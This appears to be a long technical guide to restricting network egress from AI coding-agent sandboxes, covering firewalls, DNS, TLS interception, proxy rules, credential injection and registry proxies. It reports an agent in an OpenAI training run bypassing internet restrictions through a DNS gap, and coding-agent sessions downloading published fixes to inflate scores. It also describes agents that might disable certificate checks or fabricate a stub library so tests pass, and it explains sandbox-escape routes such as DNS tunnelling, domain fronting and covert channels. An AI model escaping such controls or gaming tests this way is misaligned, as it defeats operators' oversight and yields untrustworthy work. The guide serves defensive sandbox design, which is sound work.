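None of these rules apply to the proxy's own connections, because the proxy is outside the sandbox. If it accepted a request for 169.254.169.254, it would fetch the credentials for the agent. simedw's proxy therefore refuses any name that resolves to a private, local or other non-public address. In a setup like that of the agent with the failing test, the registry proxy may well have a private address. The policy point then needs a narrow exception for it, much as Winninger's firewall did.

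The firewall can limit the amount of traffic as well as its destination. simedw's rules cap each sandbox's bandwidth, rate of new connections and number of connections open at once. These caps prevent a runaway agent from using up the whole network link, but they do little to stop theft, since a password or login token is only a few dozen characters long.

### Where the rule runs

Sandboxes differ in how far they separate the agent's programs from the host's kernel. In a container, the programs use the host's kernel directly. gVisor puts a second, smaller kernel between the programs and the host's kernel, and runs it as an ordinary program. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own complete kernel. For egress control, the important difference is which kernel or program applies the network rule.

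Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, compare several systems on this point as part of the case for their own sandbox.

| Type of sandbox | What handles the agent's system calls | Where the network rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| Container or bubblewrap | The host's kernel | A network namespace in that same kernel |
| gVisor | gVisor's own kernel | A network namespace on the host |
| Firecracker microVM | The virtual machine's kernel | The host's end of a virtual network card |
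| Sandlock | The host's kernel, which passes some calls to a supervisor | The supervisor, or the kernel for simple port rules |

A flaw in the host's kernel is most serious for a container, because the agent's programs call that kernel directly and it also enforces the network rule. With gVisor or a microVM, the programs call an inner kernel instead. If an attacker takes control of that inner kernel, their packets still pass through the host, where the rule applies.

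This advantage disappears if the operator puts the firewall inside the virtual machine. INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network* describes a developer who runs a coding agent in a virtual machine and loads nftables rules in that same machine. The rules drop outgoing traffic by default and allow little beyond the proxy, name lookups and local containers. But a program that became root inside the machine could delete them, so INNOQ stresses that only root should be able to change the rules and the files that load them. Winninger instead switches off the firewall inside the virtual machine and filters everything on the host.

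Keeping the network rule separate also makes it easier to change the sandbox. Reflection AI started with gVisor alone and later moved some tasks to microVMs because the software in those tasks didn't run correctly under gVisor. Its network component works with both, so the move didn't require different egress control.

Sandlock shows that a sandbox can restrict network access without a namespace. When a program tries to connect, the kernel pauses the call and notifies a supervisor process. The supervisor copies the destination address, checks it and makes the connection itself, using its own copy so that the program can't substitute another address after the check. Wang and Zheng, who developed Sandlock, measured about 5 milliseconds of extra start-up time, compared with roughly 300 milliseconds to start a Docker container. They describe their evaluation as preliminary.

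### Addresses and names

The rules in the worked example permit a single numeric address. This works because the operator runs the proxy and chooses its address. The same method works badly for public services.

PyPI uses a content delivery network, a company whose servers deliver pages and files for thousands of customers. A rule allowing that company's addresses would also let the agent contact its other customers' sites. The addresses change, so a rule that works today may block PyPI next month.

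Approving traffic by address would also be hard for a person to manage. INNOQ's developer first tried approving individual addresses in a firewall and gave up, partly because the developer couldn't tell which domain an address belonged to. Wang and Zheng add that allowing even the right address may be too broad, since an attacker's service can share it.

One remedy, used by Sandlock, is to look up each permitted hostname once, when the sandbox starts, and allow only the addresses found. Nobody can then redirect a permitted name during the run. This rules out wildcards, though, because Sandlock can't look up every name under a domain in advance. A long run may also lose access to a service that moves to a new address.

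#### Name-aware rules in Kubernetes

Companies that run many agents often use Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across machines. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes its standard network policies as insufficient for agents because they identify outside services by IP address, and recommends policies that accept domain names.

Cilium, a networking component for Kubernetes, provides such policies. It observes the agent's name lookups, records the addresses returned for each permitted name, and allows connections to them. The operator can write the name of the model's API in the policy, which continues to work when the API's address changes.

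This handles addresses that change, but not addresses that several sites share. The connection check still compares addresses, so if a permitted name leads to a content delivery network, the agent may be able to reach other sites at the same address. Telling those sites apart requires a component, such as a proxy, that reads the name the program requests when it connects.

Support also varies between the large cloud providers. Podala Narasimha describes the state of their services in late 2026:

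- Microsoft's AKS offers name-based rules as a paid add-on, and Microsoft warns of possible slowdowns above about 1,000 requests per second from one pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers.
- Google's GKE has its own type of rule, with a limit of 50 addresses for each name.
- Amazon's EKS has no name-based rules in its standard networking component, so operators have to add Cilium or force traffic through a proxy.

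The last option works without name-aware network rules. If the only permitted destination is a proxy with a fixed address, an ordinary address rule is enough, and the proxy can check the names. Podala Narasimha's paper reports no measurements, so we can't tell from it which approach works better in practice.

All three providers also offer private connections to their model services, which let an operator allow a private address instead of a public one. This works well for the model's API, but an operator who blocks private address ranges needs to add an exception for that address.

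### Name lookup as a second exit

An operator who blocks every connection except the one to the proxy may still allow DNS lookups, because so many programs need them. These lookups give data a second way out of the sandbox, since queries can carry data to a domain's owner and the answers can carry data back.

simedw's second attempt had this gap. Docker's "internal" networks have no default route to the outside, but Docker still gives each container a resolver. INNOQ's rules have it too, since they allow lookups to any server. The developer plans to tighten them and suggests allowing only specific resolvers.

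That would help less than it seems, and the same goes for NVIDIA's advice to use only trusted resolvers. Even a trusted resolver forwards queries it can't answer, so the data still reaches an attacker's server. Podala Narasimha's sample policy has the same gap because it limits the agent's connections to a few destinations but lets it look up any name.

#### Lookup at the proxy

The agent's sandbox usually doesn't need name lookup, because pip gives the proxy a server's name without looking up its address. If the name isn't on the allow list, the proxy can refuse before making any query, so no data leaves.

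simedw's system removes the resolver from the sandbox and drops any lookups that a program attempts anyway. The programs still need to find the proxy, so a local file in the sandbox lists its address. Some also need a setting that tells them not to look up names themselves, and Claude Code is one of these. The worked example is simpler in this respect, because the proxy setting contains a numeric address.

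Moving lookups to the proxy also prevents a mismatch between the name it checks and the address it connects to. If the sandbox supplied the address, that address might not match the approved name, and the proxy would connect to a server that nobody had approved. DNS rebinding, a related attack, returns a harmless public address on the first lookup and a private one on the second. simedw's proxy prevents this by looking up the name, checking the resulting address and connecting to that same address.

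The network rules may not block every way to look up a name. On some Linux systems, the host's resolver also accepts requests through a Unix socket. An agent in its own network namespace could still use that resolver if it can open the socket's file, and the host would send the query. The sandbox's file restrictions therefore have to hide this socket.

#### What a restricted resolver permits

Some programs can't use a proxy and need to look up names themselves. For these, an operator can provide a resolver that answers queries only for names on an approved list and refuses the rest without forwarding them. The operator can also limit which record types the resolver returns. A program that only needs to connect to a server rarely needs anything except address records, and other types can hold free text, which gives an outsider more room to send data back.

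Such a resolver still allows some communication. A query for an approved name may reach the domain owner's servers, which is harmless if the list contains only exact names that the agent could contact anyway. A wildcard entry, which permits every name under a domain, is riskier because a program can make up names that contain data, and whoever runs the domain's name servers can read the data.

### The incident of September 2026

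On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed the run's internet restrictions through a gap in the filtering of name lookups. OpenAI responded with several of the measures described above. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company restricted lookups in that environment to approved domains and record types, began deploying more detection for them, and added blocking controls at two independent layers. OpenAI says either layer alone would have prevented the access.

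The important part of that remedy is that the controls are independent. Two firewall rules in the same file aren't, because one failed start-up script could leave both inactive. For the agent with the failing test, an operator could remove the resolver from the sandbox and also have the host's firewall reject DNS lookups from the sandbox. If someone restored the resolver by mistake, the firewall would still block the lookups.

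OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't access the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring did raise an alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff weren't sure whether to stop it themselves. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI had announced in August that teams should pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It also aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of a problem, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. If the August rule covered this run, stopping it took about five times as long as it should have.

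Even if the response had met its target, the agent would have had half an hour to use the gap, so this kind of monitoring can limit how long a leak lasts but can't replace a block.

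## What the policy point can see and decide

The policy point's rules can be only as precise as the information it receives. When pip requests the missing library, the policy point may see only the server's name, or it may decrypt the traffic and inspect the whole request. More information allows more precise rules, but obtaining it adds software to the sandbox boundary and requires more cooperation from the programs inside.

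### The hostname in a CONNECT request

A program that contacts an encrypted site through a proxy first sends a short plaintext request with the word CONNECT, a hostname and a port, such as CONNECT github.com:443. If the hostname and port match the allow list, the proxy relays the encrypted traffic without reading it.

Claude Code's built-in proxy works this way by default, according to Anthropic. An operator can permit github.com and refuse every host that isn't on the allowlist. An entry that doesn't specify a port permits every port on that host.

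The proxy can't tell a download from an upload, or one repository from another. It can count the bytes in each direction, which might reveal a very large upload but not a stolen password.

The proxy also relies on the program to name its destination truthfully. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach hosts outside the allow list through domain fronting, which uses two hostnames in one connection. The proxy checks the name in the CONNECT request, but a hosting company that serves many sites from the same machines may choose the site by a second name inside the encrypted request. Some large hosting companies now reject requests with mismatched hostnames, but a sandbox operator can't force a hosting company to do this.

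This check needs no special certificates and very little code. Its main drawback is that some programs can't use a proxy. Plain SSH and most database drivers can't connect from Claude Code's sandbox even to a permitted host, so the agent with the failing test has to fetch and push its code over HTTPS.

### The server name in the TLS handshake

A firewall can redirect a program's traffic to the policy point even if the program ignores proxy settings. The program then behaves as if it had a direct connection and sends no CONNECT request, so the policy point has to get the hostname from somewhere else. It usually uses the server name indication (SNI), an unencrypted field at the start of the TLS handshake.

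Reflection AI's network component can take "TLS identity" into account where the destination, protocol and name lookups aren't enough.

As with CONNECT, the policy point can permit or refuse a host but can't inspect anything after the handshake. The operator gains compatibility because programs need no proxy configuration. But SSH and many database protocols don't start with a TLS handshake, so the policy point has no server name to read.

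OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, makes the decision for such programs when they look up a hostname. The *Policy Schema Reference* describes how an operator can permit a hostname for ordinary TCP traffic. OpenShell's own resolver then handles the lookup, and OpenShell captures the connection that follows without inspecting its contents.

The program writes the server name into the handshake, and that name doesn't have to match the packets' destination address. The policy point should therefore look up the approved name itself, as simedw's proxy does, and ignore the address the program chose.

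Clients can also hide the server name with Encrypted Client Hello, a newer addition to TLS that encrypts the real name and leaves only a general one visible, typically the hosting company's. The keys usually come from a special type of DNS record, so if the resolver returns only address records, most programs send the real name unencrypted. A program could bring the keys with it, so the policy point should refuse any handshake whose visible name isn't on the allow list.

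### The whole request

The policy point must decrypt traffic to enforce rules about repositories or uploads. TLS interception does this by splitting one encrypted connection into two. When git connects to github.com, the proxy generates a certificate for that name, signs it with the operator's certificate authority, and presents it to git. Git accepts the certificate if the sandbox trusts that authority. The proxy then opens a second encrypted connection to GitHub. It must verify GitHub's certificate itself, because git receives only the proxy's certificate.

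The proxy can now read the method, path, headers and body of each request. It can permit one repository and refuse another, and it can detect domain fronting because the inner hostname is visible too.

Paths can still be ambiguous because a slash may be encoded as %2F. If the proxy and the server interpret %2F differently, the proxy may approve one path while the server delivers another. OpenShell rejects encoded slashes by default, but npm needs them for packages whose names include an organisation, so an operator has to allow them for the npm registry.

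For some services, the method and path also reveal little about what a request does. GitHub has an API based on GraphQL, a query language in which reads and changes can both be sent as POST requests to the same path. OpenShell parses the request body to tell them apart. It can also permit one tool on an MCP server and refuse another, but it can't yet restrict what the agent passes to a permitted tool. A rule might therefore allow the agent to create an issue without controlling the issue's text.

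Each of these features adds another parser to the policy point and can slow requests. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes the delay from Cloudflare's proxy as "extremely minimal" because the proxy runs on the same machine as the sandbox, though this is a vendor's assessment of its own product. A proxy elsewhere on the network would add more delay.

#### Certificates inside the sandbox

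Interception works only if programs trust the operator's certificate authority. The operating system has a list of trusted authorities, called a trust store. Recent versions of pip normally use it, but many programs don't. Python's requests library and Node.js, which runs npm, come with their own lists.

This can produce confusing failures. The agent with the failing test might install its library and then see the test fail with a certificate error, because the test contacts a permitted web service through `requests`. An agent that doesn't know about the proxy might respond by turning off certificate checks in the project's code, which would make the test pass but leave the project insecure everywhere else it ran.

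Reflection AI installed its authority in both the system's trust store and those of individual language runtimes, and configured common package managers to use it. Environment variables cover many of the remaining cases:

```
# Programs that use OpenSSL's default settings
SSL_CERT_FILE=/etc/ssl/sandbox-ca.pem
# Python's requests library
REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE=/etc/ssl/sandbox-ca.pem
# Node.js and npm
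NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS=/etc/ssl/sandbox-ca.pem
```

The first two replace a program's usual list of trusted certificate authorities, while the third adds to it. If the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic to some hosts, the file also needs to contain the usual public certificate authorities, or Python programs will reject those hosts' real certificates.

A program with certificate pinning accepts only a particular certificate or key, so it rejects the proxy's certificate whatever the trust stores contain. Reflection AI found strict pinning incompatible with interception. Other connections require the client to prove its identity with its own certificate, which the proxy can't do for it. OpenShell lets an operator exempt the hosts involved from decryption, but its rules for those hosts can then cover only names and ports.

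In Claude Code on macOS, tools written in Go, including GitHub's command-line program, may fail certificate checks inside the sandbox. For operators who use an intercepting proxy, Anthropic recommends a setting called `enableWeakerNetworkIsolation`. As its name suggests, this setting loosens another part of the boundary to make deeper inspection work.

#### What the proxy learns

An intercepting proxy can read everything it decrypts, which may include login tokens, private source code and the agent's whole conversation with its model. An attacker who took over the proxy would get all of it, possibly from many sandboxes at once. The proxy's logs need protection too, and they shouldn't record tokens.

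The certificate authority's private key is just as sensitive, because its holder can impersonate any website to every machine that trusts the authority. The operator should keep the key outside the sandbox and use a separate authority for sandboxes, so that developers' own computers don't have to trust it.

Decrypting traffic to fewer hosts also reduces the exposure. In OpenShell, the operator chooses whether to inspect each destination. Sandlock, the lightweight sandbox described earlier, leaves HTTPS inspection off by default. Wang and Zheng explain that inspection requires programs to trust an extra certificate authority. For the agent with the failing test, decryption is most useful for GitHub, where different paths belong to different people. It adds little for the company's own registry proxy, which already reads every request.

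### The order of the rules

A policy usually contains several rules, and more than one may match the same request. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, describe a clear way to resolve this. They trained groups of agents in sandboxes whose egress proxy applies each policy in three stages:

1. an ordered list of allow and deny rules on host, path and method;
2. named presets for common registries, including PyPI, npm and the sources of Go and Rust packages;
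3. a default deny for everything else.

In an ordered list, the first matching rule applies. An operator can therefore use a preset to allow a whole registry and still block part of it with an earlier rule. Zarov and colleagues needed this for coding tasks taken from real projects, because the public Go package registry also serves later versions of those projects, which may contain the solution. They put deny rules for the project and its copies ahead of the Go preset.

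They also had a practical reason to inspect paths. In one audit, 24 of 66 sessions on a set of coding tasks had downloaded the project's repository or its published fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the rest. Some environments needed GitHub during setup, so blocking the host entirely wasn't always possible.

Other systems give deny rules priority wherever they appear. Docker's *Policies*, the documentation for its agent sandboxes, states that a deny rule wins even if an allow rule is more specific, and OpenShell also gives deny rules priority. This prevents anyone from accidentally canceling a deny rule by adding a line above it. However, an operator can't deny a host and then allow one path on it. This rarely matters under default deny, because the operator can allow that path and write no rule for the rest of the host.

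#### Four requests through a small policy

Suppose the agent with the failing test works for a company called Acme, on a repository named acme/shop. Its policy might look like this, in a simplified notation:

```
# Ordered rules: the first match decides
1  allow  POST  api.model.example  /v1/chat/completions
2  allow  GET   github.com         /acme/shop.git/info/refs
3  allow  POST  github.com         /acme/shop.git/git-upload-pack
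4  allow  POST  github.com         /acme/shop.git/git-receive-pack
5  deny   *     github.com         /**

# Presets
6  python-packages     # GET requests to packages.acme.example

# Default
7  deny   *     *                  /**
```

The preset in line 6 contains only the company's registry proxy, whereas the PyPI preset in Avalon-M1 opens the public registry. Four requests from the sandbox would have these results:

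| Request | Deciding line | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Download the missing library from packages.acme.example | 6 | Allowed |
| Fetch the latest code from acme/shop on GitHub | 2 and 3 | Allowed |
| Push code to a stranger's repository on GitHub | 5 | Refused |
| Send a request to collector.example | 7 | Refused |

The package download matches none of the ordered rules, so the preset applies. The preset's permission covers only the connection to the registry proxy, which has its own rules about packages.

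To fetch code, Git sends a GET request to find out what the repository contains, then a POST request that specifies the data to download. The POST goes to a path confusingly called git-upload-pack, because the name describes the server's side of the transfer, where GitHub uploads data to the client. A push uses git-receive-pack instead.

So a rule that permits only GET doesn't provide read-only access to Git. OpenShell's "read-only" preset, which allows GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, would block this fetch. The example rules in NVIDIA's reference therefore permit POST for git-upload-pack by name.

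The push to a stranger's repository fails at its first step, when git queries what that repository contains. A proxy that checked only hostnames would have allowed the push, because it goes to github.com, as the fetch does. That proxy would have made the same decisions as the full policy on the other three requests, so interception benefits this agent only for traffic to GitHub.

Line 5 refuses other repositories before the proxy checks the presets. Without it, if someone later added a preset that includes github.com, the proxy would allow those repositories despite the default deny.

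The proxy can refuse a connection to collector.example by its hostname, without decrypting any traffic. In Zarov and colleagues' system, a refusal returns an HTTP 403 error with a reason. An agent that reads the reason can tell its user which host the policy blocked.

Their proxy also has an audit mode, which logs the requests a policy would block but lets them pass. This helps an operator find missing rules before enforcing a new policy.

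### Wildcards and resolved addresses

Systems differ on which hostnames a wildcard entry covers. In Docker's sandboxes, `*.example.com` matches subdomains such as docs.example.com but not example.com itself, so an operator who wants both has to list example.com separately.

Hostname allowlists are easy to get wrong. Docker's sample command for allowing package managers includes `*.pypi.org` but not `pypi.org`, the host that pip contacts first. Under Docker's matching rules, the wildcard doesn't cover the bare domain, so a sandbox that started with everything blocked would still refuse pip's first request after the operator ran the command. The omission doesn't matter under Docker's "Balanced" setting, which already permits package managers.

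OpenShell accepts a wildcard only in the first part of a domain name and rejects entries as broad as `*.com`. In Claude Code, a pattern such as `example.*` affects the agent's web-reading tool but not shell commands. An operator who moves a list between systems should therefore test it with a few names that should match and a few that should not.

In OpenShell, a single `*` in a path can match slashes, so a rule for `/acme/*` covers everything under that folder, including subfolders. The safest entries name exact hosts. Hostname wildcards are riskiest on domains where anyone can open an account and get a subdomain, because they also permit sites that strangers control.

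A permitted name still has to lead to an acceptable address, which the proxy checks after looking the name up. The systems differ in what they accept:

- Claude Code's proxy refuses a name that resolves only to local addresses, which include the machine's own and the cloud metadata address. It permits names that resolve to private ranges such as those beginning with 10, so an internal registry proxy works.
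- OpenShell lets a name resolve to a private address if the operator wrote the exact name into the policy. For a wildcard, the operator also has to list the permitted addresses.

OpenShell's distinction makes sense because the operator presumably knows where packages.acme.example points. A wildcard also covers names nobody has thought about, and one of them might point to an internal database.

When Claude Code sends traffic through a corporate proxy, that proxy looks up the hostname, and Anthropic notes that Claude Code then skips its own check for local addresses. The corporate proxy has to refuse connections to those addresses instead.

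### Rules for the calling program

The controls described so far give every program in the sandbox the same permissions. OpenShell can also check which program is making the connection. Each entry in its network policy lists destinations and programs, and NVIDIA says OpenShell allows a connection only if the destination and the program both match the same entry.

A sample policy in NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox lets me restrict an AI agent to only git* (2026) allows git and GitHub's command-line tool to contact GitHub, and pip and uv (another Python installer) to contact PyPI. The agent's own program can contact neither. If a script in a library's README tried to send data to GitHub with curl, a common download tool, the proxy would block the request because the policy doesn't list curl.

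This is useful against simple malware, but hostile code can run git itself. Programs that run other programs' code are also hard to limit by name. npm is a script that Node.js executes, and NVIDIA's example for npm lists both, so any JavaScript program in the sandbox may contact the npm registry.

The agent also must not be able to replace the listed programs. OpenShell accepts patterns that cover every program in a folder, so if the agent can write to that folder, it can add a program that matches the pattern. System folders are safer because the policy can make them read-only.

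Sandlock can also inspect which command is starting, but Wang and Zheng use this only to log events or tighten other rules. They don't treat it as a boundary, because hostile code can rename a tool or write its own version. OpenShell's check is harder to evade when it names exact files in read-only folders, but it still doesn't show what the program is doing.

The sample policy blocks uploads to unlisted hosts, but NVIDIA's promotional page claims more broadly that it blocks "upload attempts". The policy permits github.com by name and port without inspecting requests, so git could push to any repository for which it had a valid login. Preventing that would take path rules like those in the four-request example.

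### Keeping secrets out of the sandbox

The agent needs to log in to GitHub to push its fix. The usual method is to put a token in an environment variable or a file, where the agent and every program it runs can read it, including a credential stealer in a library.

A proxy that can modify requests allows credential injection, in which the program sends its request without the secret and the proxy adds it on the way out. The agent never holds the secret, so it can't reveal it in a log or send it to an attacker.

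Cloudflare does this with outbound Workers, small programs that process the requests leaving a sandbox. The steps for a private code host are:

1. The operator stores the token with Cloudflare, outside the sandbox.
2. The operator writes a function for that host.
3. When the sandbox contacts the host, Cloudflare passes the request to the function.
4. The function adds the token as a header and sends the request on.

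The function also receives the sandbox's identity, so it can use a different token for each sandbox. Another Cloudflare example blocks every method except GET, so the same function can enforce rules as well as add secrets.

Cloudflare also considers giving the sandbox a proof of identity that it can exchange for a very short-lived token, so that a stolen token would expire quickly. But many services don't support the exchange, and the agent still briefly holds a working token. Injecting the real credential at the proxy avoids both problems, although the operator must trust the proxy with it.

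Some programs refuse to start without a token. For these, the sandbox can contain a placeholder that the proxy replaces with the real token. Claude Code supports this if the operator turns on its experimental TLS interception. Without interception, the proxy can't find the placeholder, so GitHub receives it unchanged and rejects the login, but the real token isn't exposed.

The operator should also specify where each secret may go. If a placeholder in Claude Code has no list of hosts, the proxy inserts the real value in requests to every permitted domain. A GitHub token could then be sent to an unrelated service. OpenShell is stricter and requires the host, port and path all to match.

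Replacing a placeholder isn't enough for services that use signed requests. Amazon's cloud requires a signature calculated from the request and a secret key, so the proxy has to recalculate it with the real key. Anthropic lists several kinds of request, including streaming uploads, that its proxy can't re-sign, so they fail when a program signs them with a placeholder.

Injection keeps the token out of the sandbox, but code in the sandbox can still use it. While the sandbox runs, a malicious library can make requests to GitHub, and the proxy will add the token to them. If the token gives write access to 50 repositories and the policy permits all of GitHub, the library can change any of the 50. The operator still needs a token limited to acme/shop, path rules that permit only that repository, or preferably both.

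The same technique can limit access to the model's API. NVIDIA's *network policies* documentation for its NemoClaw software describes a setup that permits only requests to list the available models or send a conversation. The API key stays outside the sandbox. If the proxy always replaces any key the program supplies, it also controls which account receives the conversation. Filtering by hostname can't do this, because a model provider's customers typically all use the same hostname.

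### Permitted destinations that accept data

Anyone can open an account on github.com, so a rule that permits the domain also permits repositories belonging to strangers. Docker warns that such a rule allows access to any content on the domain, including what its users have uploaded, and advises operators to permit only domains they would trust with their data. For GitHub, that advice is hard to apply to the domain as a whole, because an operator may trust the company that runs it without trusting its millions of users.

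Path rules help because they distinguish one user's repository from another's. The malware in Mistral AI's npm packages could fall back on GitHub, but the four-request policy would have refused its requests to any repository except acme/shop.

But acme/shop has to remain open, since the agent's job is to push a fix there. The agent, or a library it runs, could include a password in the commit. If the repository is public, anyone can then read the password, even though GitHub and the policy point both worked as intended. Data can also leave through the conversation with the model, because the agent has to be able to send arbitrary text to the provider. Both routes exist even if no one attacks the permitted services. An attacker who takes over one of those services creates a further problem.

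A filter for secrets may catch a token that the agent included by accident, but it can miss an encoded one.

Butler Lampson described this difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagined a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else wrote. The customer needs the program's result but wants to be sure the program can't pass the data on, for example to the program's owner.

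Lampson divided the possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels are places where the program can leave data for someone to collect, such as a file. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce. In Lampson's example, the program could hide private data in the bill it sends its owner for the customer's usage. Covert channels are effects that nobody intended for communication, such as how heavily the program loads the computer.

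All three have counterparts in the agent's sandbox. File restrictions address the first. The commit to acme/shop is a legitimate channel, like the bill. A program might create a covert channel through its choice or timing of individually harmless requests. If it can choose freely among 1,024 permitted packages, each request can convey 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024) to anyone who sees which package it picked. A 256-bit key would take 26 requests. No rule that judges requests one at a time can prevent this, though limiting the number of requests would slow it down.

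Lampson's simplest solution was total isolation, in which the program may not call any other program. A coding agent can't work under that rule unless its model and packages are already inside the sandbox. If the program is allowed to call others, each of those has to be trustworthy or confined as well.

The operator of a sandbox can't confine GitHub or the model's provider, so putting a service on the allow list means trusting it with whatever the agent can read. The most dependable way to limit the damage is to put less in the sandbox. To fix its test, the agent needs the source code of acme/shop and the missing library, but not the company's customer records or the keys to its other systems.

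## Checking packages at a registry proxy

Acme's egress policy leaves decisions about individual packages to the registry proxy at packages.acme.example. Tracing one installation shows where the proxy can intervene. Suppose the missing library is pandas, which Python programs use to work with tables.

### What pip and npm do during an installation

When the agent runs `pip install pandas`, pip goes through these steps:

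1. It reads the index page for pandas, which lists the files of every release. Each entry has a download address and normally a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents.
2. It discards files that don't suit the machine or the Python version, and normally picks the newest stable release that remains.
3. It reads that release's dependencies. pandas needs numpy and python-dateutil, and python-dateutil needs six, so pip repeats the first two steps for each of them. If two requirements conflict, it may go back to an older version.
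4. It downloads one file per package and compares it with the hash.
5. It builds the package if necessary. Most popular packages come as wheels, ready-made archives that pip only has to unpack. If there is only a source archive, pip runs the package's own build code, which can do anything the agent can do.
6. It copies the files into Python's library folder.

The proxy can leave entries out of the index in step 1 and refuse a file in step 4. It can prevent step 5 by offering only wheels. pip chooses versions and resolves dependencies inside the sandbox, so the proxy influences those steps only through what the index contains.

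`npm install` works the same way, with two relevant differences. npm records the result in a lockfile, package-lock.json, which lists the exact version, address and hash of every package. It also runs the install scripts of all the packages it fetches, including indirect dependencies, unless its settings prevent this. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites research that found an average npm package relies on 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

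Bagmar and Saraf describe `pip install` as running arbitrary code through setup.py, which is true of source archives but not of wheels. Installing a wheel runs none of the package's code, but a malicious wheel can run code the next time Python starts, as happened with LiteLLM.

### From host to package, version and file

A sandbox that allows traffic to a registry's hostname allows access to every package the registry hosts. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that PyPI had about 857,000 package names and npm about 4.2 million in July 2026. Anyone with an email address can add a package, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload.

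A general egress proxy can narrow this only a little, even if it inspects whole requests, as the proxy in *AgentBouncer* (2026) does. It can detect that pip is fetching a pandas file, but it can't determine when that version was released or whether anyone has reported it as malicious.

A registry proxy can distinguish between individual packages, versions and files because it behaves like a registry. When pip requests the index, the proxy fetches the original from PyPI, applies its rules and returns the result. It can serve pandas and block a similarly named package, serve one version of pandas and block the next, or serve a version's wheel and block its source archive.

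The operator directs pip and npm to the proxy with ordinary settings:

```
PIP_INDEX_URL=https://packages.acme.example/simple
NPM_CONFIG_REGISTRY=https://packages.acme.example/npm
```

The agent can change these settings, so they provide connectivity but don't contain the agent. The egress policy has to make the public registries unreachable. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for the sandboxes used to train coding agents, which can reach only the tunnel to the training system and a package proxy that requires authentication.

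This arrangement stops an attack that agents are bad at noticing. Bagmar and Saraf planted twelve kinds of bad installation instructions in the documentation of small Python projects and asked agents to set the projects up. They tested nine combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model in a loop. The agents reliably caught obvious misspellings of package names, but almost all of them installed packages from an untrusted index if the documentation told them to.

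The harness mattered as much as the model. In one comparison, the same model caught an untrusted local registry in 10 of 10 runs with one harness and 9 of 30 with another. When the untrusted registry was on an outside server, the second harness did better. An operator can't base a rule on behaviour that varies like this. Acme's sandbox doesn't rely on the agent's suspicion, because it blocks connections to untrusted registries either way.

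Some additional indexes are legitimate, though. Bagmar and Saraf found the address of PyTorch's index of versions for graphics cards in more than 10,000 requirements files on GitHub. If Acme's projects use that index, the registry proxy has to offer its packages too, or the installation fails.

### Filtering the index and the download

Suppose Acme wants to block pandas 3.0.6, the newest release. If the proxy removes that version from the index, pip picks the newest remaining version and the installation succeeds. If the proxy keeps the version in the index but refuses to serve the file, pip chooses 3.0.6, gets an error and stops.

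The proxy has to apply the same policy to both the index and file requests, because a program can skip the index and request a file by its address. npm may do this in ordinary use, since its lockfile already contains the addresses. An agent can also pass pip a full download address.

How much each filter matters depends on how agents pick versions. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two coding agents, running Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 60 tasks that called for a common dependency without naming it. In the Python and npm tasks, neither agent declared an outdated version in any run, mostly because they used commands such as `uv add` and `npm install`, which ask the registry for the newest release. When agents install packages this way, whoever controls the registry's index determines which version they get.

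In runs that used Maven, Java's package manager, DeepSeek by contrast declared an outdated version in 19 of 30, often typing a version number from memory. If the proxy has withdrawn that version, removing it from the index won't steer the agent to another one, so the proxy has to refuse to serve the file.

A proxy that filters a package index also has to correct the index's links and labels. PyPI's index pages link to files on pythonhosted.org, so the proxy has to replace those links with its own addresses. Otherwise pip tries to download from that host directly, which fails if the sandbox blocks the host and bypasses the package rules if the sandbox allows it. npm's index attaches labels such as "latest" to versions. If the proxy hides a version but leaves a label pointing to it, npm may look for a release that the index no longer lists.

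#### What the agent learns from a refusal

If the agent requests a version of pandas that the proxy hides, pip's error message lists the versions it found, which is usually enough for the agent to try again. If the proxy hides the whole package, the message is the same as for a package that doesn't exist. The agent may then assume it has the name wrong and try similar names, which is one way people end up installing malicious packages. A refusal that gives the reason and an alternative is safer.

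Agents seem to respond well to such messages. Sharma and colleagues' tool, YUL, looks up each dependency that an agent declares and, if a newer release exists, blocks the edit and names the version to use. After being blocked, Opus ended on the latest release in 39 of 42 runs and DeepSeek in 52 of 54. These results are good evidence that a clear correction works, but the five exceptions contradict Sharma and colleagues' claim that YUL guarantees agents never use outdated versions.

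YUL is a hook in the agent's own software that checks installation commands and edits to dependency files. A program that calls pip itself could bypass such a hook, but the proxy would still receive its request. An operator who uses both has to make the hook consult the proxy's filtered index, because otherwise the hook may require a version that the proxy blocks.

An agent that can't get pandas at all could instead write a small module named pandas that does just enough for the test to pass. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) studies this situation with repositories whose dependencies an agent can't obtain, for instance because the download needs credentials. Passing tests normally indicate that the environment works, but not if the agent may have invented part of it, so a person should look closely at any change made after a refusal.

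### Which packages to permit

Operators combine several kinds of rule, because each leaves a different gap.

| Control | What it stops | What it misses | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow list | Packages that nobody has approved | A bad release of an approved package, if the list names no versions | High, since each new dependency needs a decision |
| Deny list | Packages the operator already knows to be unwanted | Anything new | Low at first, but the list only grows |
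| Malware feed | Releases that researchers have reported | Attacks before the first report | Low, apart from false alarms |
| Advisory feed | Versions with published vulnerabilities | Malware and undiscovered flaws | Medium, because some projects need exceptions |
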